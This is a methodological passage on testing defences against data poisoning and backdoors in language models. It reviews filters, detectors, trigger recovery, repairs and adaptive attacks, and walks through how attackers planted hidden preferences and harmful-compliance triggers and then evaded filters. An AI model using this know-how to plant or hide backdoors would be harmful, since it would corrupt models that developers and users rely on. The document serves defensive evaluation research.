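*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on language models in this way, including a comparison with random removal. The attacker is either an employee of the AI lab or an AI model that the lab uses to write data or grade answers. The attacker can change the training data or the rewards and knows which defences the lab uses. The defender knows that the training is meant to make answers shorter, but not that the attacker also wants the model to love turkeys or the United Kingdom.

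The supervised attack hid a liking for the target in short answers, as the same group's Phantom Transfer attack later did. Gemma-3-12B answered 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the same model on those answers. The reinforcement-learning attack used 500 prompts, some chosen to invite talk about the target, such as a request for the best British shortbread. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above the average for that prompt, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One grader rewarded brevity, another rewarded coherence, and a third, which was poisoned, rewarded praise for the target.

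The researchers asked each model 50 times for its favourite animal or country, and gave it 50 choices between the target and an alternative. They counted an attack as successful if the model named the target more than 20% of the time or chose it more than 40% of the time. The original model named the target 0% of the time and chose it about 20% of the time.

They then applied four filters. The first removed 10% of the examples at random. The second used GPT-5-mini as a judge to look for suspicious themes in a sample of the data and then check every example against them. The third, a word-frequency filter, removed examples containing words that were unusually common in the suspect dataset compared with a clean reference dataset. The fourth, a semantic filter, removed examples that were closer in meaning to others in the suspect dataset than to the reference data.

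Each cell below gives the TPR, followed by the FPR where there were clean examples. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. The last two columns differ in whether the researchers wrote the poisoned prompts or picked them from Alpaca.

| Filter | Supervised, turkeys | Supervised, UK | RL, turkeys | RL, UK, written | RL, UK, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the data | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
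| Random | 10% | 10% | 7%, 11% | 7%, 11% | 8%, 12% |
| Judge | 4% | 10% | 19%, 0% | 7%, 3% | 23%, 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32%, 1% | 11%, 1% | 6%, 3% |
| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68%, 1% | 6%, 0% | 11%, 0% |

These poison rates are 100 to 400 times Brindlecote's. The semantic filter's best result, on the turkey prompts, corresponds to a precision of about 96% at a poison rate of 25%. With the same error rates, precision would be about 15% at a poison rate of 0.25%.

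None of the filters weakened the supervised attacks, but this is poor evidence about filters in general because every training example was poisoned. The data left after filtering was therefore still 100% poisoned. The researchers poisoned every example because the supervised attack was weak and needed about 75% poisoned data to work.

For reinforcement learning, the model chose the target less often after nearly every filter, but random removal reduced the attack about as much. Random removal leaves the share of poisoned prompts roughly unchanged, so it should have had no effect. Without this comparison, the filters would have seemed to work. Draganov and colleagues sensibly conclude that chance variation in training could explain the UK results. For turkeys, the filters detected much more of the poison and reduced the attack more than random removal did.

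The paper's results for the UK show why a single run isn't enough. With the paper's own prompts, the model chose the UK 14% of the time after the judge's filtering and 31% after random removal, although both methods had removed 7% of the poison. With the Alpaca prompts, the figures were 14% and 20%, but the model trained on the judge's selection scored only 19% on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, compared with 47% to 53% for the others. That model was probably damaged in some other way, so its low attack score isn't evidence that the filter worked. The paper says filtering didn't affect general ability, but it bases this on averages over three points in training, which can hide a collapse at the last one.

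The random comparison would also be fairer if it removed as much data as each filter did. On the written UK prompts, the semantic filter removed only about 1.5% of the data, while the random baseline removed 10%.

### The 2026 follow-up

The Phantom Transfer experiments by Draganov and colleagues covered more models and targets. To check that their filters could detect poisoned examples at all, the researchers first tested them on examples containing the trigger "BadMagick". Both the word-frequency filter and the judge found every one. On the Phantom Transfer data generated by Gemma-3, neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers used their knowledge of the attack to set it up. Without that knowledge, the judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples, but 7.8% of a comparable clean dataset.

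They then retrained four models on the filtered data for each of four targets, with one run per combination. "Informed" means the judge had a full description of the attack, or the word-frequency filter had a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

| Filter | Mean ASR after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Judge | 53.3% |
| Informed word frequency | 52.8% |
| Word frequency | 51.6% |
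| Informed judge | 47.7% |

Models trained on clean data averaged 0.25%, so even the best of these filters left nearly all of the attack's effect.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison had mixed results as a filter on GPT-4.1 Mini. The Stalin attack succeeded 0% of the time after the classifier filtered the data, compared with 59% after random removal. The United Kingdom attack succeeded 36% of the time after filtering, the same rate as after removing a random 10% of examples, even though the classifier left only 4,266 examples.

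Most of these datasets were again 100% poisoned. The main exception was a backdoor dataset of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, and the attack also worked after the informed judge filtered it. Half the data is still 200 times Brindlecote's share. The results are good evidence that these filters can't recognise this kind of poison, but weaker evidence about attackers who can supply only a small part of the data.

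### Where the false alarms fall

An FPR of 1% can do more harm when the false alarms are concentrated in one topic or language than when they are spread evenly. Suppose 2,000 of the clean Brindlecote examples are in Welsh, and 900 of the 998 false alarms fall on them. The model loses 45% of its Welsh training data and 0.1% of everything else. The overall FPR is still 1%, and testing the model in English would not reveal the loss.

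A word-frequency filter could easily do this, because Welsh words would be extremely rare in an English reference dataset. Dialect could have a similar effect. If the reference data came from American writers, the filter would flag "neighbour" and "colour" and remove the work of British contractors, even if none of them was an attacker.

In *Insider Training*, for example, Draganov and colleagues applied two of their filters to a clean dataset of harmful prompts, which developers use to teach models to refuse. They had set the filters' thresholds to produce a chosen false positive rate on Dolly, a general instruction dataset.

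| Intended FPR | Actual FPR, semantic | Actual FPR, word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

At the loosest setting, the word-frequency filter would have deleted more than three quarters of the data meant to teach refusal. Losing that data would make the model less safe. It could also help an attacker who wants the model to comply with harmful requests, because fewer clean examples would counteract the poisoned ones.

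Evaluators should report the filter's false positive rate separately for each language, major topic and data source, and test the retrained model on each group that lost a large share of its examples.

### Setting the threshold

The table above also shows that the actual FPR can be very sensitive to the threshold. Doubling the intended FPR from 5% to 10% raised the actual rate almost sevenfold. This is probably because the word-frequency filter removes every example containing a suspicious word, so a slightly lower threshold can flag a word that appears in most of the dataset.

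Many evaluations set the threshold using information that a developer wouldn't have, most commonly the amount of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* set its filters to flag 2% of the examples, the share that was poisoned in the original mixture. Even with this help, the best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, and most found no poison. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes that, before DPO, the developer remove the K preference pairs with the highest impact, which leaves her to choose K. If an attacker had altered 250 pairs, choosing 50 would leave at least 200 of them in the data, and choosing 1,000 would remove at least 750 clean pairs.

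*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) points out that the defender doesn't know the poison rate, which may be zero, so a defence shouldn't depend too much on guessing it correctly. An evaluator can test for this dependence by giving the filter some guesses several times too high and others several times too low.

Some filters require information about the attack. SCOUT, by Afane and colleagues, takes the attacker's target label as an input. A developer could run it once for each label, but its threshold is a percentile of the words' influence, which nearly always selects some words even in clean data. Each extra run would therefore probably remove more clean examples. The method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) identified poisoned examples almost perfectly at a poison rate of 5%, but it starts from a prompt that has already triggered the backdoor,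 so it is useful for investigating a known attack but not for screening new data.

GradSentry automatically sets its threshold at the lowest point between two peaks in a smoothed histogram of the scores, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones. When it can't find two clear peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, which its developers based on their own results. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, the second peak would probably be too small to find, so GradSentry would use the fixed value. The best threshold in the developers' experiments ranged from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral to about 0.82 for Llama-2 on WebQA, so 0.7 could cause many false alarms on some combinations of model and data.

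Assuming a trusted clean reference dataset also favours the defence. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) considers two cases for simple classifiers. In the first, the defender builds the outlier detector independently of the poisoned data, and none of the attacks considered could raise the error above 4% on two image datasets, even after adding 30% poison. In the second, which the paper calls more realistic, the defender uses the poisoned data to calculate what is normal, so the attacker can influence the result. If the contractor who planted "speaking as a neighbour" had also written part of Brindlecote's reference set, the phrase would look ordinary.

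In a fair test, the evaluator sets the filter's threshold before adding any poison, using examples that come from the same sources as the training data and that the developer could realistically have checked by hand. She then measures the FPR on other clean examples. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 of these with no false alarms, and another 3,000 for each language she wants to make the same claim about.

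## Testing defences that inspect or repair a trained model

A filter can't help a developer who has already trained on the poisoned data, or who downloaded a finished model and never saw the data. She can only examine the model or change its weights to try to remove the backdoor. Defences for this situation attempt three tasks, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

| Task | Result | Usual measure | What the defender may have |
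|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A probability that the model is poisoned | True and false positive rates over many models | Weights, and sometimes other models known to be clean or poisoned |
| Trigger recovery | A suspected trigger | Match with the real trigger, and how often the payload follows it | Weights, and a way to recognise the payload |
| Repair | An altered model | Attack success and clean performance, before and after | Weights and some clean data, and sometimes the payload or the trigger |

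The last column matters because methods for the same task can start with different information. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a repair for a developer who already knows the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) assumes that she knows the payload but not the trigger, and *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri et al., 2026) assumes that she knows neither. Ranking the three by remaining attack success would favour the methods that start with more information.

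### What defence papers report

Abad and colleagues drew their 183 papers almost entirely from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences in those papers operate on a trained model.

About 65% of the papers at AI conferences report the ASR, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% report the ASR and only 39% report clean accuracy. At least two in five of the security papers therefore give an ASR without clean accuracy, though some may measure ordinary performance in another way. Only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy the attack was, and about 5% report run time. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, although such discussion has become more common.

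The tests also concentrate on a few old attacks. The two most common are BadNets, which stamps a small pattern on training images, and Blended, which mixes a second image faintly into them. Both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most-used attacks dates from 2021. The usual datasets are MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of defences are tested on one of these two, but in their conclusion that 73% are tested on nothing else. The first claim is more plausible, because most papers use three datasets.

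### When a defence destroys the model

Abad and colleagues then ran some of the defences themselves. The table shows their average results for five defences that work on trained models, tested on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes.

| Defence | ASR at 1% poison | Clean accuracy at 1% poison | Clean accuracy with no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 0.1% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
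| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 68.3% |
| Scale-Up | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

AIBD has the lowest ASR by a wide margin, but its clean accuracy is close to the 1% expected from random guessing, so the model it leaves is almost useless. Reporting only the ASR would make AIBD look like a near-perfect defence. Accuracy is just as poor when there is no poison (last column), so the poison isn't the cause.

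The ranking also depends on the dataset. Metasift, a defence that works before training, left 12.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the same poison rate. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs, it kept about 71% and reduced attack success to below 1%. Abad and colleagues also scored how consistent each defence's ASR was across datasets. I-BAU was among the most consistent, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K was close to zero, and a consistent ASR is of little use if the defence achieves it by destroying the model's accuracy.

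These experiments cover only images, so a developer of chat models can't rely on the percentages or the ranking. The developer still needs to test clean performance and try the defence on a poison-free model. Both tests probably matter more for a chat model because it has many abilities that a defence could damage, rather than the one main ability of a classifier.

### Blind tests of detectors

An evaluator who knows which models are poisoned can unintentionally tune a detector to them. To prevent this, TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, hid the models it used for scoring. Teams submitted programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on isolated machines with no internet access. The programme wanted detectors that work automatically, and sending out the models would have let people study them by hand. Teams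 could submit roughly every 12 hours, so NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check whether teams had adapted their detectors to the hidden models.

The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. An even split is efficient for comparing detectors, but it overstates the precision a developer would get, as it does with filters.

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, the penalty is

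−log(probability given to the correct answer).

Under log loss, a detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of being poisoned gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.9% gets 6.9, although both misclassify the model. As a result, teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities and avoiding extreme values. The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector separates poisoned models from clean ones but doesn't give the developer a threshold. An evaluator should therefore also fix a threshold in advance and report the false positive rate on new clean models.

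Two approaches did well in the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, and worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare them with. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the payload. It needs much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach as the models got larger. The evidence for language models is thinner than the total suggests, since the two detection rounds on large language models had 12 and 136 test models.

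Average scores can also hide a weakness against one attack. In a round on Android malware classifiers, an existing detector had an area under the curve of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

False positives were a persistent problem. Detectors flagged clean models that were inaccurate, or that an unusual input could fool even though nobody had trained them to respond to it. The evaluators reduced false positives by making their models as accurate and robust as they could. This helps isolate the effect of the backdoor, but a developer's own clean models may be less accurate or robust, so a realistic test should include some mediocre ones.

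### Recovering a hidden trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a blind test of trigger recovery. The organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B with RLHF, each with a different secret trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. Contestants knew the payload and received the models, most of the data and a clean reward model, which gives lower rewards to more harmful answers. For each model, they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made answers as harmful as possible when added to any request. The organisers scored the strings by reward on 2,300 private test prompts.

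There were 12 valid entries. For each of the top three, the last column shows how much of the gap between no trigger and the real triggers the entry closed.

| Strings added to the requests | Total reward over five models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| The real triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

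The competition scored a string by its effect, not by whether it matched the trigger. On the fourth model, the second-placed contestant found the exact trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and scored −5.2. The winning team got a better score, −7.1, with a string that shared no tokens with the trigger, but a developer who searched the training data for that string would find no poisoned examples.

Some strings can also make an unpoisoned model comply with harmful requests. Finding one reveals a weakness in the model, but not necessarily a backdoor. The competition couldn't distinguish the two because all five models were poisoned, and the contestants knew it. An evaluator should run the same search on an unpoisoned control model, test each recovered string on both models, and report separately whether it matches the real trigger.

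The winners also had help that a developer would seldom have. The top two entries compared the five models to find the tokens whose internal representations differed most. For four of the models, this let the winning team cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that real defenders are unlikely to have several near-identical models poisoned in different ways. The 25% poison rate was also five times the rate required for a successful attack, which may have made the triggers easier to find.

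### A sound test of a repair

TrojAI's later rounds tested repairs as well, and combined two measurements into a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before × (clean performance after ÷ clean performance before).

For language models, clean performance was the score on MMLU. The table shows five of the seven entries from a leaderboard in late 2024.

| Rank by fidelity | ASR after repair | MMLU, poisoned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
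|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.520 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 0.507 |
| 3 | 76.1% | 59.1% | 59.0% | 0.455 |
| 6 | 40.5% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.298 |
| 7 | 58.3% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 0.224 |

The sixth entry has the lowest ASR, but its MMLU score matches random guessing among four options. This is the language-model version of AIBD's result. The third entry has the same name as the template code that NIST gave every team, so four of the seven entries apparently did worse than the example. No entry came close to removing the backdoors, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

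The published scores don't seem to follow the formula. If an average ASR of 66.3% remained, the first factor could average at most 0.34. A fidelity of 0.520 would then require the repair to raise the MMLU score by half.

Fidelity also doesn't account for the clean control's rate. For Brindlecote, a perfect repair would cut praise from 85% to the control's 35% and score only 0.59. A repair that cut praise too far, to 5%, would score 0.94 if it did no other damage. It is better to report the measurements separately, as in this invented example.

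| Model | Praise with the trigger | Appliance questions correct | Praise with the trigger after 500 more steps of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 85% | 79% | 51% |
| Poisoned, repaired | 38% | 76% | 47% |
| Poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning at equal cost | 72% | 79% | 50% |
| Clean control | 35% | 80% | 34% |
| Clean control, repaired | 34% | 77% | 34% |

The repair reduces the poison's measured effect from 50 points to 4, and ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computing does much worse. The repair also lowers the model's score on appliance questions by three points. It lowers the clean control's score by the same amount, so the loss comes from the repair and not the poison. A developer who doesn't know whether her model is poisoned would have to accept that loss either way.

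In the last column, more clean training brings praise back up to 47%, so the repair suppressed much of the backdoor without removing it. Cui and colleagues saw a similar rebound in a real experiment.

A harsher test is to poison the repaired model again and count how many examples it takes to restore the backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes this test on an image-and-text model. After two older repairs, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought back a high ASR, while the paper's own method was more resistant. The evaluator should also train a never-poisoned model on the same examples. If it learns the backdoor just as quickly, the result shows only that backdoors are easy to plant.

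Tests of clean performance have to include safety, which a general exam doesn't measure. Kim and colleagues found the direction in which a trigger shifted the model's internal activations, and removed that direction from the weights. This made the model more likely to give harmful answers, because the direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse requests. Their full method protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor.

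They also measure how far a repair shifts the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts, which can reveal changes that no benchmark covers. But their target is the poisoned model's behaviour without the trigger, so if the poison had also created a general bias, a repair that preserved it would count as ideal. Using a clean control as the target avoids this problem, but only evaluators who trained the models themselves will have one.

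A repair can also change what the trigger does. Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in software agents built on Qwen3-8B, then added a second, known backdoor. In 19 of 115 experiments, the original trigger began to activate the second backdoor's payload. An evaluator who checked only for the original payload would conclude that the attack was gone. Evaluators should therefore read some triggered outputs and compare them with the same model's untriggered ones.

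The evaluator should give competing defences the same information about the attack and equal tuning, and should report tuning time and run time on the same hardware. Several of the image defences failed to finish within ten hours, and some took longer on clean models than on poisoned ones.

### *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*

Iwahana and colleagues propose a simple repair. The developer plants her own backdoor, with a trigger she knows and the payload she suspects, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this also removes the unknown backdoor, which may rely on the same internal changes. As evidence, they show that triggers for the same payload shift the model's activations in similar directions, especially in the later layers.

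In the main tests, the payload was harmful compliance. The developer's trigger was the word "BadMagic", and the unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. Each table cell gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, followed by a helpfulness score out of 10.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
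| Random string | 83.8%, 5.30 | 57.6%, 5.40 | 8.1%, 1.59 | 1.0%, 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9%, 5.21 | 87.9%, 5.44 | 58.6%, 4.74 | 7.1%, 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8%, 5.04 | 24.2%, 5.32 | 16.2%, 4.56 | 2.0%, 5.19 |

These are large reductions, and the method also worked on models from two other families. Unlike many papers, this one reports attack success and helpfulness before and after the repair. The method took under nine minutes per model on one GPU, but the paper gives no run times for the rival methods.

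The claim that helpfulness didn't suffer holds better for some models than for others. Mistral-7B's score fell by 10% to 13% when the researchers repaired an already poisoned model. In a separate test, they added the developer's backdoor during the original training, and Mistral's accuracy on untriggered maths problems fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. That test used 200 problems, so the drop could be due to chance.

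The evaluation is weak because it counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, and because it used only 99 test prompts and one training run. The repair trains the model to refuse, so it may have taught the model to add an apology without always withholding the harmful content. Reading the repaired model's answers to the 99 prompts would show whether this happened.

The paper has no unpoisoned model for comparison, and its own results show the need for one. Before using biblical style as the developer's trigger, the researchers tested it on models whose only backdoor responded to the random string. By the refusal-phrase measure, these models already complied with 77% to 86% of harmful requests written in that style. Rewriting a request in an archaic style evidently prevents most refusals by itself. Some of the 92.9% for Shakespearean style probably has the same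 cause. If so, the repair partly taught the model to refuse oddly written requests.

The researchers also didn't apply the repair to a poison-free model. This is a serious gap because the method starts by planting a backdoor, and most developers who used it would be adding one to a clean model. The developer's trigger rarely worked after the repair, with an ASR of at most 3% in the main tests, but the paper doesn't test whether further training restores either backdoor.

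The comparison with rival methods is only partly fair. The researchers mostly used default settings for all the methods, including their own. But they pruned only the LoRA weights, setting about 0.15% of the model's parameters to zero, so the failure of pruning here is weak evidence about pruning in general. They also left out the most informative rival, which is to train the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" without planting a backdoor first. Including it would show whether the planting step achieves anything.

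The method also depends on the developer guessing the payload correctly. When the developer's backdoor produced insults and the unknown one produced harmful compliance, the unknown backdoor's ASR fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and rose slightly on Mistral.

Huang and colleagues had better results without knowing the payload. They report that planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, but the other outcomes they list account for only 44 of the 115 experiments (38%), so the true share may be 62%. After they trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. Their payloads were all unauthorised actions with software tools, such as deleting a file or transferring money, so the payloads may have had more in common with each other than insults and harmful compliance do. One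 model that behaved normally still had traces of the original trigger in its internal activations.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that the same idea failed in a model that finds documents for a search agent. The defender's own backdoor worked on 100% of the training pairs checked after planting and on none after removal, but the original backdoor survived. A developer who uses this kind of repair therefore can't conclude that the attacker's trigger has stopped working just because her own has.

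## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Researchers usually test a defence on attacks that existed when they designed it, but a real attacker can read the paper before attacking. For about 80% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, the attacker can also download the code.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack to test it, because the old one was built for the earlier version.

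### Assumptions that failed

Every filter relies on a measurable difference between poisoned and clean examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the assumption that each poisoned example looks anomalous, using linear classifiers and five filters. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. One, for instance, scored examples by their distance from the average of their class, and another by their distance from their nearest neighbours. The attacker aimed to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor.

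None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the filters. They then designed new attacks that took the filters into account. With 3% poison, these attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam dataset, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, even against the most effective filter. Much of the increase depended on knowledge of the filters. When the researchers removed the part of one attack that accounted for one of the filters, the error on Enron reached only 10%.

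The assumption failed because an attacker can coordinate her examples, and a filter that looks for isolated examples won't flag one that has several others like it nearby. However, the attack that the researchers tried on handwritten 1s and 7s had no appreciable effect. The filters were also fully automatic, so a person might have noticed poison that they missed.

Research on adversarial examples shows that a defence can withstand its developers' own adaptive attacks and still be weak. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly, after training, to make a classifier err. By 2020 nearly every paper on defences against such inputs included an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen of these defences and got past all of them.

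One defence, for example, assumed that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to random noise. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of them, and their own adaptive attack had little success. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. Another defence was reported to have 50.0% accuracy under attack, but its real accuracy was 0.16%. In another case, a better attack only lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

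The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack built for a different defence. Automated tools also couldn't replace attacks designed for each defence. The best tool available covered four of the thirteen defences, and only partly succeeded against two that the researchers broke completely.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) applied the same thinking to data poisoning in image classifiers. Many filters train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each image. These filters rely on the poisoned and clean images in a class forming separate clusters, and delete the cluster that looks suspicious. The researchers found such clusters for six earlier attacks, then designed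 two attacks to suppress this separation. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for SPECTRE, the strongest of the four filters they tested.

| Attack | ASR without a filter | Poison removed | ASR after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier attacks | 89.0% to 99.9% | 96.4% to 100% | 0.8% to 7.7% |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive, patch trigger | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

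The first row alone makes the problem look solved. The other three filters were weaker even against old attacks, and two of them removed none of the poison from the Blended attack. Under the adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues still found some difference between the poisoned and clean images when they knew which were which, so a better filter might find it too.

### How poisoning differs

In work on adversarial examples, the attacker has the finished model and can try inputs until one works. A poisoner has to commit to her examples before training starts, often gets only one attempt, and may never see the resulting model. The developer can keep the data, inspect the trained model, and apply a defence invented after she wrote them.

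*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests running many attacks and scoring the defence against the most successful one for each input. That is reasonable when the attacker can pick a different attack for each input. But a poisoner has to choose one version of the poisoned dataset in advance, because each version needs its own training run. The evaluator should therefore use trial runs to choose an attack, then report how it does on new runs.

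A poisoner can have more than one chance to succeed. She can first rehearse privately on open models with published defences, as Muhamed and colleagues did when they selected poisoned examples over a few hundred rounds of fine-tuning. A poisoned public dataset may also stay online for years and reach many developers, so releasing it once can lead to many attempts. If she types the trigger herself, she can act again after the model's release.

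### How much should the attacker know?

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They acknowledge that a real attacker might not have all this, but argue that a defence should hold even against one who does. This standard is reasonable because employees can leak the details of a defence or exploit them themselves, and nobody can measure how long a secret will last. The attacker may also know things the defender doesn't, such as which predictions the attack is meant to change.

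The argument against this test is that a developer could reject a useful defence because it fails against an attacker who doesn't exist. A contractor who writes kettle questions is unlikely to know the filter's threshold or what the other contractors wrote. Gaps in an attacker's knowledge can make a defence more effective. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, the defender sometimes used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against most of the filters, but the filter that discards examples the model fits poorly became much more effective.

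A useful rule from cryptography is to assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. A key has to be hard to guess and easy to replace. A randomly chosen set of reference examples might serve as a key, but the general design of a filter can't, because replacing it would take months of research.

The sensible compromise is to report results at several levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker doesn't know there is a defence. At the second, she knows its general type. At the third, she has its code but not its threshold or reference data, and at the highest she knows everything about it. The developer can then decide which level fits its contractors and see how much protection it would lose if a secret leaked.

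### A procedure for the evaluator

Suppose the Brindlecote developer wants to test a word-frequency filter. The evaluator first writes down the assumption behind the filter, that poisoned examples share words or phrases that are rarer in a clean reference dataset.

She can test that assumption before anyone designs an attack. She plants 250 examples for each of several triggers, including a topic with no fixed wording, and compares the filter's scores for poisoned and clean examples. If the scores overlap for some triggers, she knows where the defence is weak. Qi and colleagues did a similar check using a standard measure of how well two clusters separate, which runs from 0 to 1 in their paper. The six earlier attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09.

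Next, a colleague who didn't design the filter plays the attacker. He can train trial models and revise the poison after each one, but he has to stay within the same budget of 250 examples, which should include every example he inserts or alters. Qi and colleagues report a poison count of 150, but they count only the images that carry the payload. Their adaptive attacks altered another 150 or 300 images, for totals of 300 or 450. The extra poison alone probably doesn't explain the attacks' success, because they became easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 payload images. Still, a comparison with equal totals would have been fairer.

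That last result also means the colleague should be free to use fewer than 250 examples. In most security tests, more resources can only help the attacker, but here a smaller number of poisoned examples may be harder to find.

The payload must still work after filtering, because poison that does nothing can easily get past a filter. In one series of experiments, Qi and colleagues made their blended attack progressively harder to detect. SPECTRE removed none of the poison from the hardest version to detect, but the attack success rate without any filter had fallen from 89.0% to 56.5%. The evaluator therefore has to filter the data, retrain the model and compare its praise for Brindlecote with that of the clean control. She should also check that the filter's false positive rate is the same in every test, since a stricter threshold would make the defence look better while discarding more clean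 data.

Finally, the evaluator reports how many versions of the attack she tried, how many trial models she trained and how long the work took. The time can depend heavily on the method. Two of the attacks by Koh and colleagues both reached 17% error on Enron, but one took 286 minutes and the other 27 seconds. The slow one was impractical on the larger IMDB dataset, so an evaluator who had only that method might have concluded that IMDB was safe.

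The results for Brindlecote could look like this, with invented numbers. Each attack uses 250 examples, the clean control produces praise for the kettles 35% of the time, and the rates come from new training runs done after the colleague has finished tuning.

| What the attacker knows | Praise without the filter | Praise with the filter | Trial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the filter | 85% | 37% | 0 |
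| Its general type | 81% | 52% | 20 |
| Its code, but not its threshold or reference data | 79% | 66% | 60 |
| Everything | 78% | 74% | 60 |

The filter removes almost all of the poison's effect when the attacker doesn't know about it. Against an attacker who knows everything, 39 of the effect's 43 points remain. Keeping the threshold and reference data secret lowers praise by only eight points, so the developer shouldn't rely on secrecy. She might still use the filter, but only to stop careless attackers.

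It would also help to plot the best result so far against the number of trial models. If the attack was still improving at the sixtieth model, 74% underestimates what an attacker could achieve with more trials.

### Recognising a weak adaptive test

Many adaptive tests consist of one modified attack that its designers never tuned. Qi and colleagues show that such tests can be misleading. Their blended attack combined two changes to an older attack, and they also tested each change separately.

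| Version of the attack | ASR without a filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Second change only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Both changes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

A researcher who had thought of only the second change could have truthfully reported that SPECTRE cut an adaptive attack from 89% to 9%, but this would have shown only that the researcher had stopped looking for stronger attacks too early.

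An adaptive attack tests a defence only if it works when the defence is absent. Suppose a paper reports that its adaptive attack on the Brindlecote filter produced praise in 38% of answers. If the same attack produced praise in 39% of answers with no filter, and the clean control did so in 35%, the poison had little effect even without the filter. Papers should therefore always report the adaptive attack's success rate on an undefended model.

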